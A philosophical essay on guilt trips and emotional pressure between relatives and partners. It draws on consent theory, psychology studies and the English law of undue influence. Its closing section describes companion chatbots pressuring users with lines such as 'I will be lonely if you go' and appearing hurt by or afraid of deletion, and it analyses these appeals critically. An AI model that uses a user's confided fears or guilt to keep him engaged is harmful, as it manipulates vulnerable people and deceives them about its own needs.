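Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have special responsibilities towards those who are particularly vulnerable to their actions and choices. This idea, combined with that of exploitation, gives a second explanation, which suits the move case well. The woman depends on her partner for company that she could not easily find elsewhere, so he is responsible for protecting her from loneliness, or at least for not benefiting from her fear of it. He took unfair advantage of her by using that fear to win a concession that a less dependent woman would have refused.

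This is less convincing in the sister's case. She relied on her brother to keep her informed, but she had a home and a life of her own, and until he acted her position was no weaker than his. Their father was the one who depended on other people. The brother used their father's dependence to put pressure on her, and theories of exploitation usually deal with only two parties. If her conscience counts as a weak point, then every decent person is in a weak position, and we would still need to know when using it is unfair.

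Joel Feinberg's example of a lecherous millionaire also involves a third party, a child whose mother can't afford an operation the child desperately needs. The millionaire offers to pay if the mother will go to bed with him. Philosophers disagree about whether he coerces her, since he may have no duty to pay for anyone's operation. White suggests that, if his offer does seem coercive, it is because he makes his help depend on sex when he ought to decide whether to help on other grounds. The mother should not have to see herself as answerable for her child going without the operation merely because she refused to sleep with a man. On this reading, the millionaire, like the brother, relies on a woman's concern for someone helpless and makes her answerable for a decision that was partly or wholly his.

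The larger difficulty is with the word "unfair", since parents also use their children's dependence to get them to brush their teeth. Vrousalis, in *Domination as Disempowering Power*, says that any acceptable theory of social power must distinguish the power of parents, doctors and teachers from that of robbers, pimps and drug-pushers. He looks for the distinction in how power relates to normative reasons, the considerations that count for or against doing something. We need a similar distinction here, because one person's dependence on another would make abuse easy and very harmful, but it doesn't show whether any has occurred.

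### Using what someone has confided

Most of us would be more upset if someone read our dream journal without permission than if they read our notes on birds. In *What is Intimacy?*, Gunkel explains this with the idea of intimate zones, features of a person that she tends to hide and that are important to how she sees herself. Exposing them makes her vulnerable because other people can then change her in fundamental ways, so she needs to control who sees them.

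Gunkel defines intimacy by starting from the zones, whereas many writers start from close relationships. An act is intimate if it exposes a zone, and a relationship is intimate if such acts are characteristic of it. This explains how people who barely know each other can be intimate. In one of Gunkel's examples, a lost and exhausted traveller in Japan starts crying on a train, then spends an hour telling a kind stranger, whom he never meets again, what he fears about travelling alone.

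For the move case, the argument is that the woman's dread of living alone belongs to an intimate zone, that she let her partner see it on the understanding that he would not use it against her, and that he then used it to get his way. The premise about an understanding is not Gunkel's. Gunkel is mostly concerned with exposure without consent, and this woman told her partner freely. But consent to exposure usually covers only some purposes. A patient who undresses for a doctor has not agreed to let him take photographs for his friends. People generally confide their fears because they want to be comforted or understood, and the listener knows this.

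Unlike talk of dependence, this explanation takes into account that the man could use her fear only because she had trusted him. It also explains why his remark would have been wrong even if she had laughed and stayed where she was. He would have gained nothing, but she would still have had good reason to be hurt.

He might have known about her fear without hearing it from her. Gunkel notes that sitting next to someone in a coffee shop every day for years will probably reveal intimate things, such as how they look when they are confused or joyful. A partner who shares her home will see far more. If he had worked out her fear for himself, using it would not strictly be breaking a confidence. But she could not have lived with him without letting him see such things, and she did not let him see them so that he could use them to win arguments.

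At the other extreme, she might have published a book about her fear. Gunkel counts Roxane Gay's memoir *Hunger* as intimate although anyone can buy it. An estate agent who read the woman's book and played on her fear to sell her a house would not be betraying a confidence, but he would still be acting shabbily. So betrayal can't be the only thing wrong with playing on people's fears.

It also does not explain the care case, because the sister's sense of duty is no secret. Her aunts, her colleagues and probably the hospital staff could have told the brother that she would not leave their father stranded.

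Sometimes it may even be right to use what someone has confided to pressure them. Suppose the woman has found a lump in her breast and refuses to see a doctor. Her partner, who has tried everything else, tells her to imagine being seriously ill and alone. He is using the same fear, and she may resent it just as much, but few people would say he should have kept quiet.

### Abusing the power that a relationship gives

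When Barack Obama became president, Illinois governor Rod Blagojevich had the job of filling his Senate seat. According to investigators, Blagojevich tried to sell it. Dorsey (2025) begins *Abuse of Power* with this example and argues that people abuse power when they have it because of a social practice and use it in ways they can't reasonably expect to promote the purpose of that power.

Abusing power differs from simply acting wrongly. A senator who pushes through large tax cuts for the rich at the expense of the poor may be acting unjustly, but he is using his office for the kind of work it exists to do. Abuse of power also does not have to be selfish. An employer who makes an employee embezzle money for a friend abuses his power as much as one who keeps the money. Dorsey counts informal power as well as a position's official powers, as long as the person has it because of the position.

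The power someone has as a partner could meet this condition. The man in the move case can influence the woman because they share a home, she is attached to him and he knows what frightens her, all of which comes from their relationship. The next premise is that such influence has a purpose, presumably to help two people look after each other and run a life together. Dorsey argues that people under someone's power can fittingly expect him to keep to its purpose, meaning that they may resent it if he doesn't. On Dorsey's account, this expectation either is a reason for him to keep to the purpose or shows that he has one. Using the woman's fear to settle an argument about cities doesn't serve that purpose, so the man had a reason not to do it.

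The conclusion is fairly weak, because Dorsey doesn't think that abusing power is always wrong. He imagines an employee who distrusts medicine and refuses his child a routine treatment that the child will die without. His employer threatens him with a bad performance review unless he takes the child to a doctor. She has abused her power, which exists for the sake of the firm, but she may have been right to do it. There was still a reason against it, because paying him $2,000 to take the child would have been better, if that would have worked. Similarly, the man whose partner has found a lump may be right to use pressure, but he has reason to try everything else first.

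Outside public life and business, Dorsey discusses parents and children. In one example, a vain politician insists that his children introduce him at campaign events with exaggerated stories about what a good father he is. Dorsey also mentions marriage as a practice whose purpose may have changed over the centuries. Friendship is a more doubtful case because friends may have no settled roles and friendship may have no purpose beyond itself.

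Even in a family, it can be hard to say what a power is for. The brother was able to pressure his sister because he was handling the arrangements, and the purpose of that role was to get their father properly looked after. Dorsey holds that an official who makes every decision to get re-elected is not abusing his power if this can reasonably be expected to go along with good government. The brother could similarly argue that he foresaw that his sister would take their father in and look after him well, which she did. The natural reply is that he was also supposed to divide the work fairly, but it would be hard to show that this was part of the role's purpose without first deciding what he owed her.

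Practices can also have bad purposes. On Dorsey's account, a judge who imposes three years in prison for shoplifting a packet of gum does not abuse her power if an appalling law requires the sentence. By the same reasoning, if a family's customs assign all care of the old to daughters, a son who leaves their father's care to his sister does not abuse his power, because he uses it as the family expects. Dorsey can answer that legitimate expectations don't come only from the purpose of a power. An unjustly convicted prisoner can legitimately expect the warden to release him, although the purpose of a warden's power is to keep people in prison. But then the sister's complaint rests on the unfair division of care, and calling her brother's conduct an abuse of power adds nothing to it.

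### Promises, needs, ultimatums and hard bargains

A man has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but by Friday he would rather go to the coast. She reminds him of his promise. She is relying on his conscience to stop him from refusing, much as the brother relied on his sister's. But she hasn't given him a new duty or dropped one of her own. He made the promise, and it is up to him to keep it. Her reminder isn't wrong under any of the four explanations. The result would be different if he had promised nothing and she had cancelled the removal van because she knew he would never leave her on the pavement with her furniture. That would be wrong according to the explanation about responsibility, because she would have given him a new duty by dropping her own, as the brother did to his sister.

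It also helps with people who disclose a real need. Someone recovering from an operation tells a friend that she can't manage her shopping. The friend now has a reason to help, and perhaps a duty, but the need existed whether or not anyone mentioned it. By contrast, a writer in one of White's examples threatens to burn the only copy of his manuscript unless a woman goes out with him. He has every right to burn it, but his career is his own responsibility, and the threat shifts that responsibility to her. A father who says he will stop eating unless his daughter visits does the same with his health. Disclosing a need and shifting responsibility can be hard to tell apart in practice, because someone who talks about harming himself may be disclosing a need in the only way he can.

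A.J. Julius would use a different test. Roughly, he thinks I should not try to get you to do something unless you will be acting on reasons that don't depend on me. White objects that this would forbid a basketball coach to make late players run laps, which is harmless even though it gives them a new reason to be punctual. White's test is whether the new reason is one that they should not have had to consider.

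The ultimatum about drinking is the most revealing test of these explanations. A woman tells her partner that she will leave unless he stops drinking. He has nowhere else to live, and he once told her in confidence that he could not face life without her. The pressure on him is severe. She is using his dependence to get what she wants, and she knows from what he told her how well this is likely to work. She therefore seems to act wrongly under both the explanation that appeals to dependence and the one that appeals to confidences. Defenders of these explanations can reply that she does not take unfair advantage of him, or that she is using what she knows for his good. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely mainly on fairness or his good, rather than on dependence or confidences, to explain whether the pressure is wrong.

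White has a better answer, drawn from a second version of the story about Red and Gold. If Red threatens to reveal the affair unless Gold confesses it herself, the threat doesn't seem objectionable in the way the demand for money was. Unlike a payment, a confession affects whether Red still needs to step in. Similarly, the woman wants to leave because of the drinking, so she is right to let her decision depend on whether it stops. It would be different if she offered to put up with the drinking in return for his half of their savings. On Dorsey's account, she also does nothing wrong when her condition is that he stop drinking, if a partner's influence exists partly to keep the two of them from ruining their lives.

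The remaining case is hard bargaining between equals, such as White's example of a customer who threatens to go elsewhere unless a car dealer includes an extended warranty. Nobody would object to that. The explanation based on dependence trivially permits this, because equals by definition don't depend on each other in lopsided ways. Dorsey's account is more informative because it explains why the same tactic can be harmless in a car sale and nasty between a couple. Each side of a commercial deal is supposed to pursue its own gain, while a couple's influence over each other has some other purpose.

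Suppose, though, that two friends with similar incomes are haggling over a piano, and the seller has admitted over a drink that he can't pay this month's rent. The buyer then halves her offer. She isn't responsible for his rent, so she hasn't shifted a responsibility onto him, but she has used his admission against him. White's explanation doesn't account for this, just as it didn't account for the move case.

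White's explanation still separates the cases best. It counts the brother's conduct as wrong but none of the four innocent kinds of pressure, and it explains the difference between cases that look almost alike, such as the demand for a confession and the demand for money. It is incomplete only where someone uses another person's fear to pressure them without changing the facts or the responsibilities. The best explanation of those cases is that one person used what the other had confided against them. Dependence mostly affects how serious this is, since a confided fear is far more useful against someone who can't easily leave. Dorsey's account covers both cases, but only after we have decided what families and couples are for, and even then it gives us only a reason that other reasons may outweigh.

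So the brother probably did a different kind of wrong from the man in the move case. The brother made his sister carry a responsibility that was partly his, while the man used his partner's trust against her. We don't need to find a single fault behind both. A particularly ruthless person could do both at once, for example by cancelling his mother's carers because his sister had told him in confidence that she still felt guilty about their father's death.

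### What guilt does to couples

On all four explanations, the pressure can be wrong without doing lasting damage. But people who complain of guilt trips often mean that guilt trips harm a relationship, and psychologists have studied whether they do.

Girme and colleagues (2014), in *Attachment anxiety and reactions to relationship threat*, studied people high in attachment anxiety, who worry a lot about whether their partners love them and will stay. One of their two studies looked at how people felt on days when their partner criticised them or they were in conflict. In the other, the researchers observed couples discussing a conflict, and independent coders rated how much each person tried to make the other feel guilty. More anxious people felt more hurt and exaggerated their hurt in ways that induced guilt, and their partners did feel guiltier.

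When their partners felt guiltier, anxious people had a more stable sense of their partner's commitment and thought better of the relationship, but the partners' own satisfaction fell. The drop was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't tell us how large it was. For people low in anxiety, a partner's guilt brought no such benefit and had harmful effects.

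These findings don't fit well with the view that the stronger partner puts pressure on the dependent one. The more insecure people applied the pressure, apparently because they were afraid of losing someone. The findings also make it harder to distinguish disclosing a need from exerting pressure, because anxious people felt more hurt than others did and also showed more hurt than they felt. An anxious woman who shows her partner that she is hurt may be both telling him how she feels and manipulating him.

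Jayamaha, Antonellis and Overall (2016), in *Attachment insecurity and inducing guilt to produce desired change in romantic partners*, examined across three studies who uses guilt to get a partner to change and how well it works. Here too, more anxious people used this kind of indirect pressure more. People evidently use guilt to get concessions as well as reassurance, which brings it closer to the bargaining in the move case.

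More open pressure doesn't seem to do couples much good either. In *The Role of Communication in Romantic Attachment and Relationship Satisfaction*, a study of couples, more anxious partners were more likely to make demands in arguments, whether the other person withdrew or made demands in return. Both partners tended to be less satisfied a year later. This is worse than the pattern for guilt, where the anxious partner at least felt better, but the two studies measured different things. The link also doesn't prove that the demands caused the dissatisfaction, since people may make more demands when something is already going wrong.

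In *Development and Psychometric Analysis of an Emotional Blackmail Scale*, Kuo, Huang and Chang say that most studies of emotional blackmail deal with intimate relationships or organisations, and they developed a questionnaire for parents and children. A mother could make her son feel guilty enough to comply either by reminding him of a real promise or by inventing a grievance. Measuring how guilty he feels would not be enough to tell these cases apart, because a researcher would have to find out what he actually owed her.

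## Does agreement given under such pressure count as consent?

The sister and the woman in the move case both said yes under pressure from a man close to them. Nobody would let a robber rely on a yes he had extracted. Neither man was a robber, though, and each might later tell the woman that she had agreed.

Ferzan (2018) explains in *Consent and Coercion* that to consent is to drop a claim you would otherwise have against someone. A dinner guest who walks into your house would be trespassing if you hadn't let him in. A promise, by contrast, gives the person who makes it a new duty. What the sister said on the telephone was closer to a promise than to consent, but coercion can invalidate either. Philosophers have argued about this most fully in the case of sex between partners, where the right to refuse is about as clear as any right can be.

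### Blaming someone for saying no

Patwardhan takes many of his examples from online forums and advice columns. In one example, a woman had been married for twelve years and had three children and a stressful job in child protection. Her husband sulked and complained for hours whenever she was too tired for sex, and she was so sick of the guilt that she was ready to leave him.

According to Patwardhan, a sulker withdraws to show that he wants the other person to give him what he was after, distract him or comfort him. He is more angry than sad or worried, so his sulking is usually a way of blaming the other person, who will find the blame hard to answer because he has said almost nothing to dispute. He may not realise that he is sulking.

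Patwardhan argues that such a man often wrongs his partner even if she never gives in, because she did nothing wrong by refusing and can tell that he blames her for it. Blaming someone close to you for something that was not wrong often wrongs them if they notice. Some philosophers think people can have sexual obligations, for instance because they made a promise or because a partner's pleasure deserves some return. But the woman on the forum had made no such promise, and she was exhausted.

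The claim that undeserved blame wrongs someone rests on the harm that blame does. The husband thinks worse of his wife and feels hostile towards her. She may start to criticise herself and feel guilty. They can no longer count on each other's good will, which makes it less safe to be open. She has to explain herself or make amends, and she may come to believe, falsely, that she ought not to refuse. Deserved blame can hurt in several of these ways too, but it may also improve someone or lead to an apology that she owes. Undeserved blame seldom has any such justification, and harming someone without justification wrongs her.

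Wertheimer objected that unjustified anger is often merely boorish, part of the "rough and tumble of life". On one reading, his worry is that if every small hurt were a wrong, people would constantly have to watch their behaviour and apologise. Patwardhan answers that breaking a promise can wrong someone even when it does her little harm, and that a brief apology is often enough to put it right. He also points out that the harm is not small when a man repeatedly sulks for hours at someone who lives with him. This second answer is safer because it holds even if Wertheimer is right about minor hurts.

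### When she gives in

If the sulking succeeds, Patwardhan thinks that the man often commits a further and more serious wrong, because his partner has agreed without really consenting. He starts from a man who tells a woman that he will hit her unless she lets him touch her, and works out what makes her agreement worthless. He arrives at five conditions, which together are enough to show that coercion has undermined someone's consent:

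- She is sufficiently confident that he will do a certain thing unless she agrees.
- He would wrong her by doing it.
- He caused her confidence by his words or conduct, whether intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- She agrees because she prefers that to facing what he would do.
- It is reasonable for her to agree for that reason.

The man does not have to state a threat. A woman who has lived through many sulks knows how the evening will go if she says no, and he usually knows that she knows. The argument about blame shows why he would wrong her by carrying on. According to Patwardhan, the conditions can hold even before a sulk begins. One 71-year-old woman had long gone along with her 80-year-old husband's wishes because he sulked whenever she turned him down.

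The dispute is mostly about whether giving in is reasonable. Patwardhan says it is when an ordinary person would find agreeing less harmful than the sulk or any other way out, and the target has no easy remedy. He argues that many cases meet both conditions. A long sulk can affect the children too. Distracting a sulker takes effort and often fails, and walking out is seldom easy. To stop minding the sulk, a wife would have to care less about her husband. Friends could talk to him, but he might hold that against her too. One woman, whose husband would otherwise sulk for three days, called giving in "the lesser of two evils".

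If Patwardhan is right, some pressure that seems to involve no threat is coercive. The target can see that her partner will keep wronging her until she agrees, which gives her the same kind of reason to agree as a spoken threat would.

He says non-consensual sex varies in seriousness, as theft does, and he does not conclude that all such cases should be crimes. A couple who have recognised what went wrong may be repairing it themselves, and a prosecution could interfere. A man may not be culpable if his upbringing left him justifiably ignorant that his blame was misplaced, but he still has to make amends.

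Requiring that it be reasonable to give in has an awkward consequence. Suppose a man sulks until his partner lets him choose the colour of a room. She loses little by agreeing, so it is reasonable to agree for the sake of peace, and her agreement doesn't count as consent. Now suppose he sulks until she signs over her savings. Most people would endure a long silence before doing that, so giving in isn't reasonable, and her agreement seems more likely to count the more he takes from her. This is mainly a problem for Conly, Wertheimer and Ferzan, who require reasonableness. Patwardhan doubts that it is needed and includes it because they do. He can avoid the problem because his conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

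### The two families

The man in the move case did not sulk, and his remark does not meet the conditions. His partner may fear that he will leave, but she can't be confident that he will, since he has no settled plan to leave and doesn't claim to have one. He also probably wouldn't wrong her by leaving.

The conditions fit better if he instead answers in monosyllables for three weeks and treats her as selfish for wanting to stay in her own city. Wanting to stay isn't wrong, so the blame is misplaced, and she can see that it will continue until she agrees. But moving means giving up her job and most of her friends. Whether an ordinary person would do that to end his sulking depends on how bad it is and how long she expects it to last.

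The care case comes closer without any changes. The brother has made sure his sister is certain that he will leave their father without a bed unless she agrees. She would rather take her father in than see him stranded, which is plainly reasonable. The doubtful condition is that her brother would wrong *her* by leaving their father stranded, since he would mainly be wronging their father. If White's account of shifted responsibility extends to the brother, he would wrong her too, and all five conditions would hold. Her promise to him would then be as worthless as one he had obtained by threatening her.

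A case that fails the conditions may still involve invalid consent. Patwardhan mentions philosophers who would loosen almost all of them. Claudia Card seems to suggest that a threatening atmosphere can be enough, and Dougherty argues that fear can invalidate consent even if the other person didn't cause it. On Dougherty's view, the woman's agreement to move could be defective even if her partner had never mentioned coping alone, but only if what she feared was serious enough to undermine consent.

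### Why the agreement might stand

Conly thinks that most emotional pressure leaves consent intact. *Sex under pressure*, Anderson's reply to her, sets out Conly's reasoning. She regards much seduction as deliberately inducing weakness of will, so that someone agrees to what she would have turned down after a moment's calm thought. This may be unpleasant, but Conly compares it to a high-pressure sale. Someone who invests in a relative's hopeless scheme because he kept pestering her has lost her money foolishly, but he has not robbed her. Conly also thinks no one has a right to a relationship without pain, so the prospect of pain does not amount to coercion.

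Conly's best example involves no pressure. A tired woman sleeps with her husband before he leaves on a two-week trip, partly because he would like it. He won't sulk or be angry if she doesn't, but he will be a little less happy. It would be absurd to deny that she consents. The example shows that another person's feelings can influence a decision without making consent invalid. Patwardhan can accept this because the husband doesn't blame his wife for anything, but for the same reason the example doesn't help to defend a husband who does blame his wife.

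As Anderson presents it, Wertheimer also accepted such agreements as valid because respecting a woman's sexual autonomy means giving her considerable authority to decide what she will permit. If she would rather sleep with an inconsiderate man than wait for a better one, she exercises that authority by saying yes, and declaring her consent invalid takes it away. Similarly, if the woman in the move case could never validly agree to anything while she was afraid of living alone, she could hardly make any decision with her partner.

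Following Berman, Ferzan separates two questions that people confuse when they argue about coercion: whether the person applying pressure acted wrongfully, and whether the target's choice was too constrained to count. If Charles threatens to throw eggs at David's house unless David kills someone, Charles acts wrongfully, but the threat does not excuse the killing. Ferzan adds that someone who obtains consent by a wrongful threat may not take advantage of it, even if the other person gave it freely enough for it to count.

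She compares this with two legal rules. A court may refuse to convict a person whom the police induced to commit a crime, and a claimant may lose a claim if his own misconduct helped to produce it. The misconduct must be connected with the claim. In one American case, a company sued a cinema for infringing the copyright in its films, and the cinema objected that the films were obscene. The court rejected the objection because the alleged obscenity had nothing to do with the infringement. By the same reasoning, the brother's general bad character would not release his sister from her agreement, but his scheme to get it might.

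Ferzan applies her distinction to a much-discussed 2018 account of a woman's date with a famous actor who kept pressing her for sex. Some commentators called his conduct assault, while others said she could simply have left. Ferzan thinks both sides might have been partly right. The woman may have had enough choice for her consent to count, and the man may still have acted wrongly by pestering her and benefiting from the result.

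The date is a useful contrast because the two barely knew each other, so he had little of the leverage that closeness gives. "Just leave" is reasonable advice for many people on a bad first date, but a woman who shares a home and three children with the man pressuring her would find it much harder to follow.

According to Patwardhan, Ferzan denies that it can be reasonable to submit to sulking or a guilt trip. Her example is a teenager who sulks until a parent buys ice cream, and she says good parents don't give in to their children's whims. Patwardhan replies that parents have a special duty to hold out, which partners do not have towards each other. He is right that the example is a poor guide to marriage, because a tired wife who gives in is failing nobody, whereas a parent who gives in too easily may be failing the child.

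### Whom does an agreement bind her to?

Ferzan also discusses an example of Berman's that is very similar to the care case. A man who has borrowed his neighbour's lawnmower tells her that he won't return it unless she collects his child from school, and she agrees. Berman thought that she was then obliged to go, because leaving the child waiting would be wrong. Ferzan thinks that she owes the man nothing, so if she doesn't turn up and the school fines him $100, he can't ask her for the money.

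In the other example, a man holds a gun to a woman's head and tells her to watch his child at a swimming pool. She nods, and he goes off for a drink. Her nod is part of the reason the child is in danger, so she still must not walk away and let the child drown. But she owes this to the child, not to the man.

The sister's promise works in the same way. Because her duty is to her father, she can't back out on the morning of the discharge, even if her promise to her brother wasn't binding. But if she later moves their father to a good care home, her brother has no grounds to complain that she broke her promise.

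By the same reasoning, if the man in the move case got his partner's agreement by wrongly using her fear, and she changed her mind a month later, he couldn't accuse her of breaking her word, even if he had already turned down a job in her city. But if they had a child who had already changed schools, the child would have a claim on both of them that didn't depend on how the man got her to agree.

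Ferzan's argument concerns wrongful threats, and neither man made a clear one. But she says that people should not profit from other kinds of wrongdoing either, and that her arguments could extend to exploitation and deception. The harder problem is how much the wrong must have contributed to the agreement. Ferzan thinks any contribution is enough. This seems too strict for couples, since few long discussions about money or children are free of unfair remarks. If one such remark could cancel any agreement that followed, couples could rarely rely on their agreements. It would be more sensible to ask whether the woman would have agreed without the wrong.

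Ferzan also drafts a possible offence of obtaining sex by threatening to breach a legal or moral duty to the other person. She tentatively decides against making it a crime, partly because she worries that the law would be treating women paternalistically.

### What valid consent leaves out

Woodard, in *Bad Sex and Consent*, argues that people expect too much of consent. In her view, it is a minimal standard that at best distinguishes sex from rape, and sex that meets it can still harm or wrong someone. She counts sulking among the psychological pressures that can make consensual sex harmful or wrongful. The psychologist Nicola Gavey interviewed a woman who sometimes agreed to sex after an hour of coaxing so that she could go to sleep and her partner would relax.

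According to Woodard, the person applying pressure in such cases uses the target's agency against her. He wants her to decide, and he arranges things so that she will decide his way. Afterwards she may feel like an accomplice, as the sister might.

Woodard separates this from pressure that comes from social expectations. Jessica goes on a date with Drew, lets him pay, and feels that she now owes him sex. Drew is clearly to blame if he knows this and exploits it. Woodard thinks that if he knows, he should probably try to make clear that she owes him nothing. If he doesn't know, through no fault of his own, it is hard to blame him. Brothers and husbands rarely have this excuse, because they have usually had years to notice what the other person thinks she owes.

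In a third kind of case, someone suspects that her partner would go ahead even if she refused, and she agrees partly because she is afraid to find out. A milder version could occur in the move case, where the woman might say yes early on because she doesn't want to discover that her partner would go without her. She would then never learn whether he would have stayed.

Woodard doesn't stretch the word "rape" to cover all of this, because many people who have had such experiences don't think the word fits, and some would find it traumatic to apply it to themselves. They say they lack language for what happened, and having only "rape" and "just sex" to choose from doesn't give them any. Patwardhan also avoids the word and agrees that sulking can involve wrongs unrelated to consent, but the two disagree about whether a typical victim of prolonged sulking has consented. The answer matters a great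 deal for sex, because without consent the man had no permission to touch her. It matters less for the sister, who can complain about her brother's scheme whether or not her promise was valid.

Anderson thinks that Conly and Wertheimer, by asking only whether a person consented or was coerced, leave out the social conditions in which she decided. Some men use violence to get sex, and he argues that this makes other men's pressure more effective. Conly's comparison with money misses this, because the existence of robbers doesn't make a persuasive relative who wants money any harder to resist. A woman whose partner has already ignored ordinary courtesy can't be sure where he will stop. Even if he is unwilling to hurt her, he benefits from her uncertainty unless he deliberately removes it.

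Anderson cites studies suggesting that women use verbal pressure on reluctant men about as often as men use it on women, though he says he can't vouch for them. If they are right, the tactics alone can't explain why such pressure is more serious for women. He does not insist that a woman's consent under these conditions is invalid, but argues that a man can be taking unfair advantage of her circumstances even if it is valid. The brother in the care case had a similar, less frightening but equally useful advantage if everyone in the family already assumed that looking after their father was a daughter's job.

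### Undue influence

Courts have to answer this question when they decide whether a contract or a gift stands. English law treats threats, including economic ones, as duress, and false statements as misrepresentation. Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts can also undo a transaction between people in a relationship of trust even if nobody threatened or lied.

One example is *Allcard v Skinner*, an 1887 Court of Appeal case. A woman had joined a religious sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given her property to its head. The sisterhood's rules discouraged her from seeking outside advice. The judges found no fraud or crude pressure, but thought she could have recovered what remained of her gifts if she had asked in time. She lost because she sued about six years after leaving the sisterhood.

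The leading modern judgment is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals together in 2001. In each, a wife had used her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said she had signed under his undue influence. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, distinguished open pressure, such as unlawful threats, from taking unfair advantage of influence gained over another person through a relationship. The second can happen without any specific act of persuasion.

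It is hard to prove what happens between a husband and wife at home, so the law helps the person who wants to undo a transaction by applying a presumption of undue influence. She has to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, typically over her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The court will then normally infer undue influence unless the other side produces satisfactory evidence against it. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law assumes that one party has influence and doesn't allow him to deny it. But the transaction must still call for an explanation, as it does when a patient gives her doctor her house rather than a Christmas present.

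Marriage is not on the list, so a wife has to prove that she relied on her husband in this way. Lord Nicholls also thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for an explanation, since the two usually prosper or suffer together. He warned against condemning a husband for hopes and exaggerations expected of a reasonable husband in his position. Like Conly, he allowed for some ordinary family persuasion.

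The other side can rebut the presumption by showing that she acted of her own free will. The usual evidence is that she had independent advice, but this isn't always enough. Lord Nicholls pointed out that a person may fully understand what she is doing, such as making a large gift, and still be acting under another's undue influence. The woman in the move case understood what moving would involve. If her agreement was defective, it was because of how her partner got it, and a better explanation of the plan would not have fixed that.

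In *Etridge*, the banks wanted to rely on the wives' signatures, so the judgment set out what a bank should do when a wife offers to stand surety for her husband's debts. The bank should contact her directly and get written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, explain the documents and the risks in plain language, and make clear that she has a choice. A bank that does this can normally enforce the agreement even if the husband did exert undue influence. The bank can therefore rely on a signature that the husband could not, much as the sister's father can still rely on her even though her brother may not be able to hold her to her promise.

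This doctrine would be of little use to the sister or the woman in the move case. Courts generally presume that relatives and couples don't intend their domestic arrangements to be legally binding, so there is no contract to set aside. That would change if property were involved. Suppose the woman sells her flat and gives her partner half the money. If she had let him manage her finances, she could ask a court to presume undue influence, and he would have to show that she had made the gift freely. If she had always managed her own money, the presumption would be harder to raise, but Lord Nicholls said that the doctrine also covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. The sister would have more difficulty if she signed over her share of their father's house to her brother. She would hardly trust him by then, so she would probably have to prove what he had done.

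An hour alone with a solicitor might help the woman in the move case, who would at least hear from someone else that she was free to refuse. It would help the sister less, because any honest adviser would have to tell her that she was not free to refuse.

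## Could an AI system exert pressure of this kind?

Some people now confide in software much as the woman in the move case confided in her partner. A companion chatbot is an AI system that a firm offers as a friend, partner or confidant, such as Replika or Character.AI. People also use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT this way. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72 per cent had used AI companions. One in three said they had chosen one over a real person for a serious conversation.

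In the human cases, pressure needed four things. Each man knew the woman's weak points, had a relationship with her that gave her something to lose by refusing, and wanted something from her. Each also had something to exploit, which was a real duty in the sister's case and a poor fallback in the other woman's.

### What a companion chatbot has to work with

In an invented example, a retired teacher lives alone and has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year. He has told it that he dreads empty evenings, that he promised his daughter he would stop drinking, and that his mother forgets to take her tablets.

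Knowledge of his weak points is the easiest condition to meet, because he typed them in and the software stores them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) lists stored personal details and adaptation to someone's psychological traits among the features that can make a system more persuasive. In one of its examples, a model picks out highly neurotic people and sends them frightening messages. For pressure, it is enough that the software produces different words for a man who fears loneliness than for one who doesn't, whether or not it knows anything in the way a brother does.

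Only the teacher is exposed, too. Lange points out that a friend who hears a confidence has usually confided something in return, which gives both friends a reason to be careful. The chatbot has no secrets that the teacher could reveal.

A user's attachment to an AI system can make refusing it hard, even though he can close the app and the system can't sulk around the house or complain to his daughter. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), people tended to express dependence on their chatbots after disclosing their problems and receiving support. One was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, described daily use while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

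Many users would lose nothing like this by refusing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some studies link heavy use of AI companions to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on dependence. A user may therefore lose a great deal or nothing by refusing a companion, as a person may by refusing a brother.

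The firm's aim is easy to identify, since it wants the teacher to keep subscribing, but an aim in the software is much harder to identify. Whether there is a duty or a weak fallback that could be used to apply pressure depends on what the chatbot's messages appeal to.

### "I will be lonely if you go"

Suppose the teacher mentions that he has joined a choir and will be out on Tuesdays, and the reply on his screen reads, "I will be lonely if you go." *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), a deliberately speculative paper, cites a report of companions making similar appeals, describing themselves as hurt by, or afraid of, users deleting or abandoning their accounts.

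If the system has no interests, the sentence is false. It deceives him if he believes it and someone, most likely the firm, intended him to. Knox and colleagues list deception among the harms of companions that appear to suffer, though they admit that it is hard to check whether the suffering is real.

But the teacher may not believe it. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who knew that his companion was "an AI, a program" and still cared what happened to her. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) also describes users who struggle to reconcile their feelings with what they know about the machine. If the teacher believes nothing false and feels guilty anyway, the message works as emotional blackmail does. He owes the chatbot nothing, so he does nothing wrong by going to choir. If he had set the character up as a jealous lover for his own amusement, the message would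 be more like dialogue in a play.

If the system does have interests, the sentence could still be false, because a being can have interests without being lonely. A chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it, for example, may never spend time alone. But if the system really would be lonely, it is disclosing a need, like a convalescent who says she can't manage her shopping, and the teacher may owe it something.

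How much the customer owes the companion depends on who else could meet its need. The firm could give it other company, or perhaps alter it so that it no longer minded being alone. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that people who created such beings would probably owe them more than they owe human strangers, roughly as parents do their children. A firm that built a being to depend on one customer, and then relied on his conscience to keep him paying, would have shifted its own responsibility onto him, as the brother did in the care case. The companion would be in a position like the father's, because the firm would be using its need to put pressure on the customer.

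Nobody can yet say with confidence which supposition is right. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the reasons to think some present systems have wellbeing are good but inconclusive, and that the doubt may never go away. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) is more sceptical, holding that current systems may be moral patients (beings whose interests count morally) only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way.

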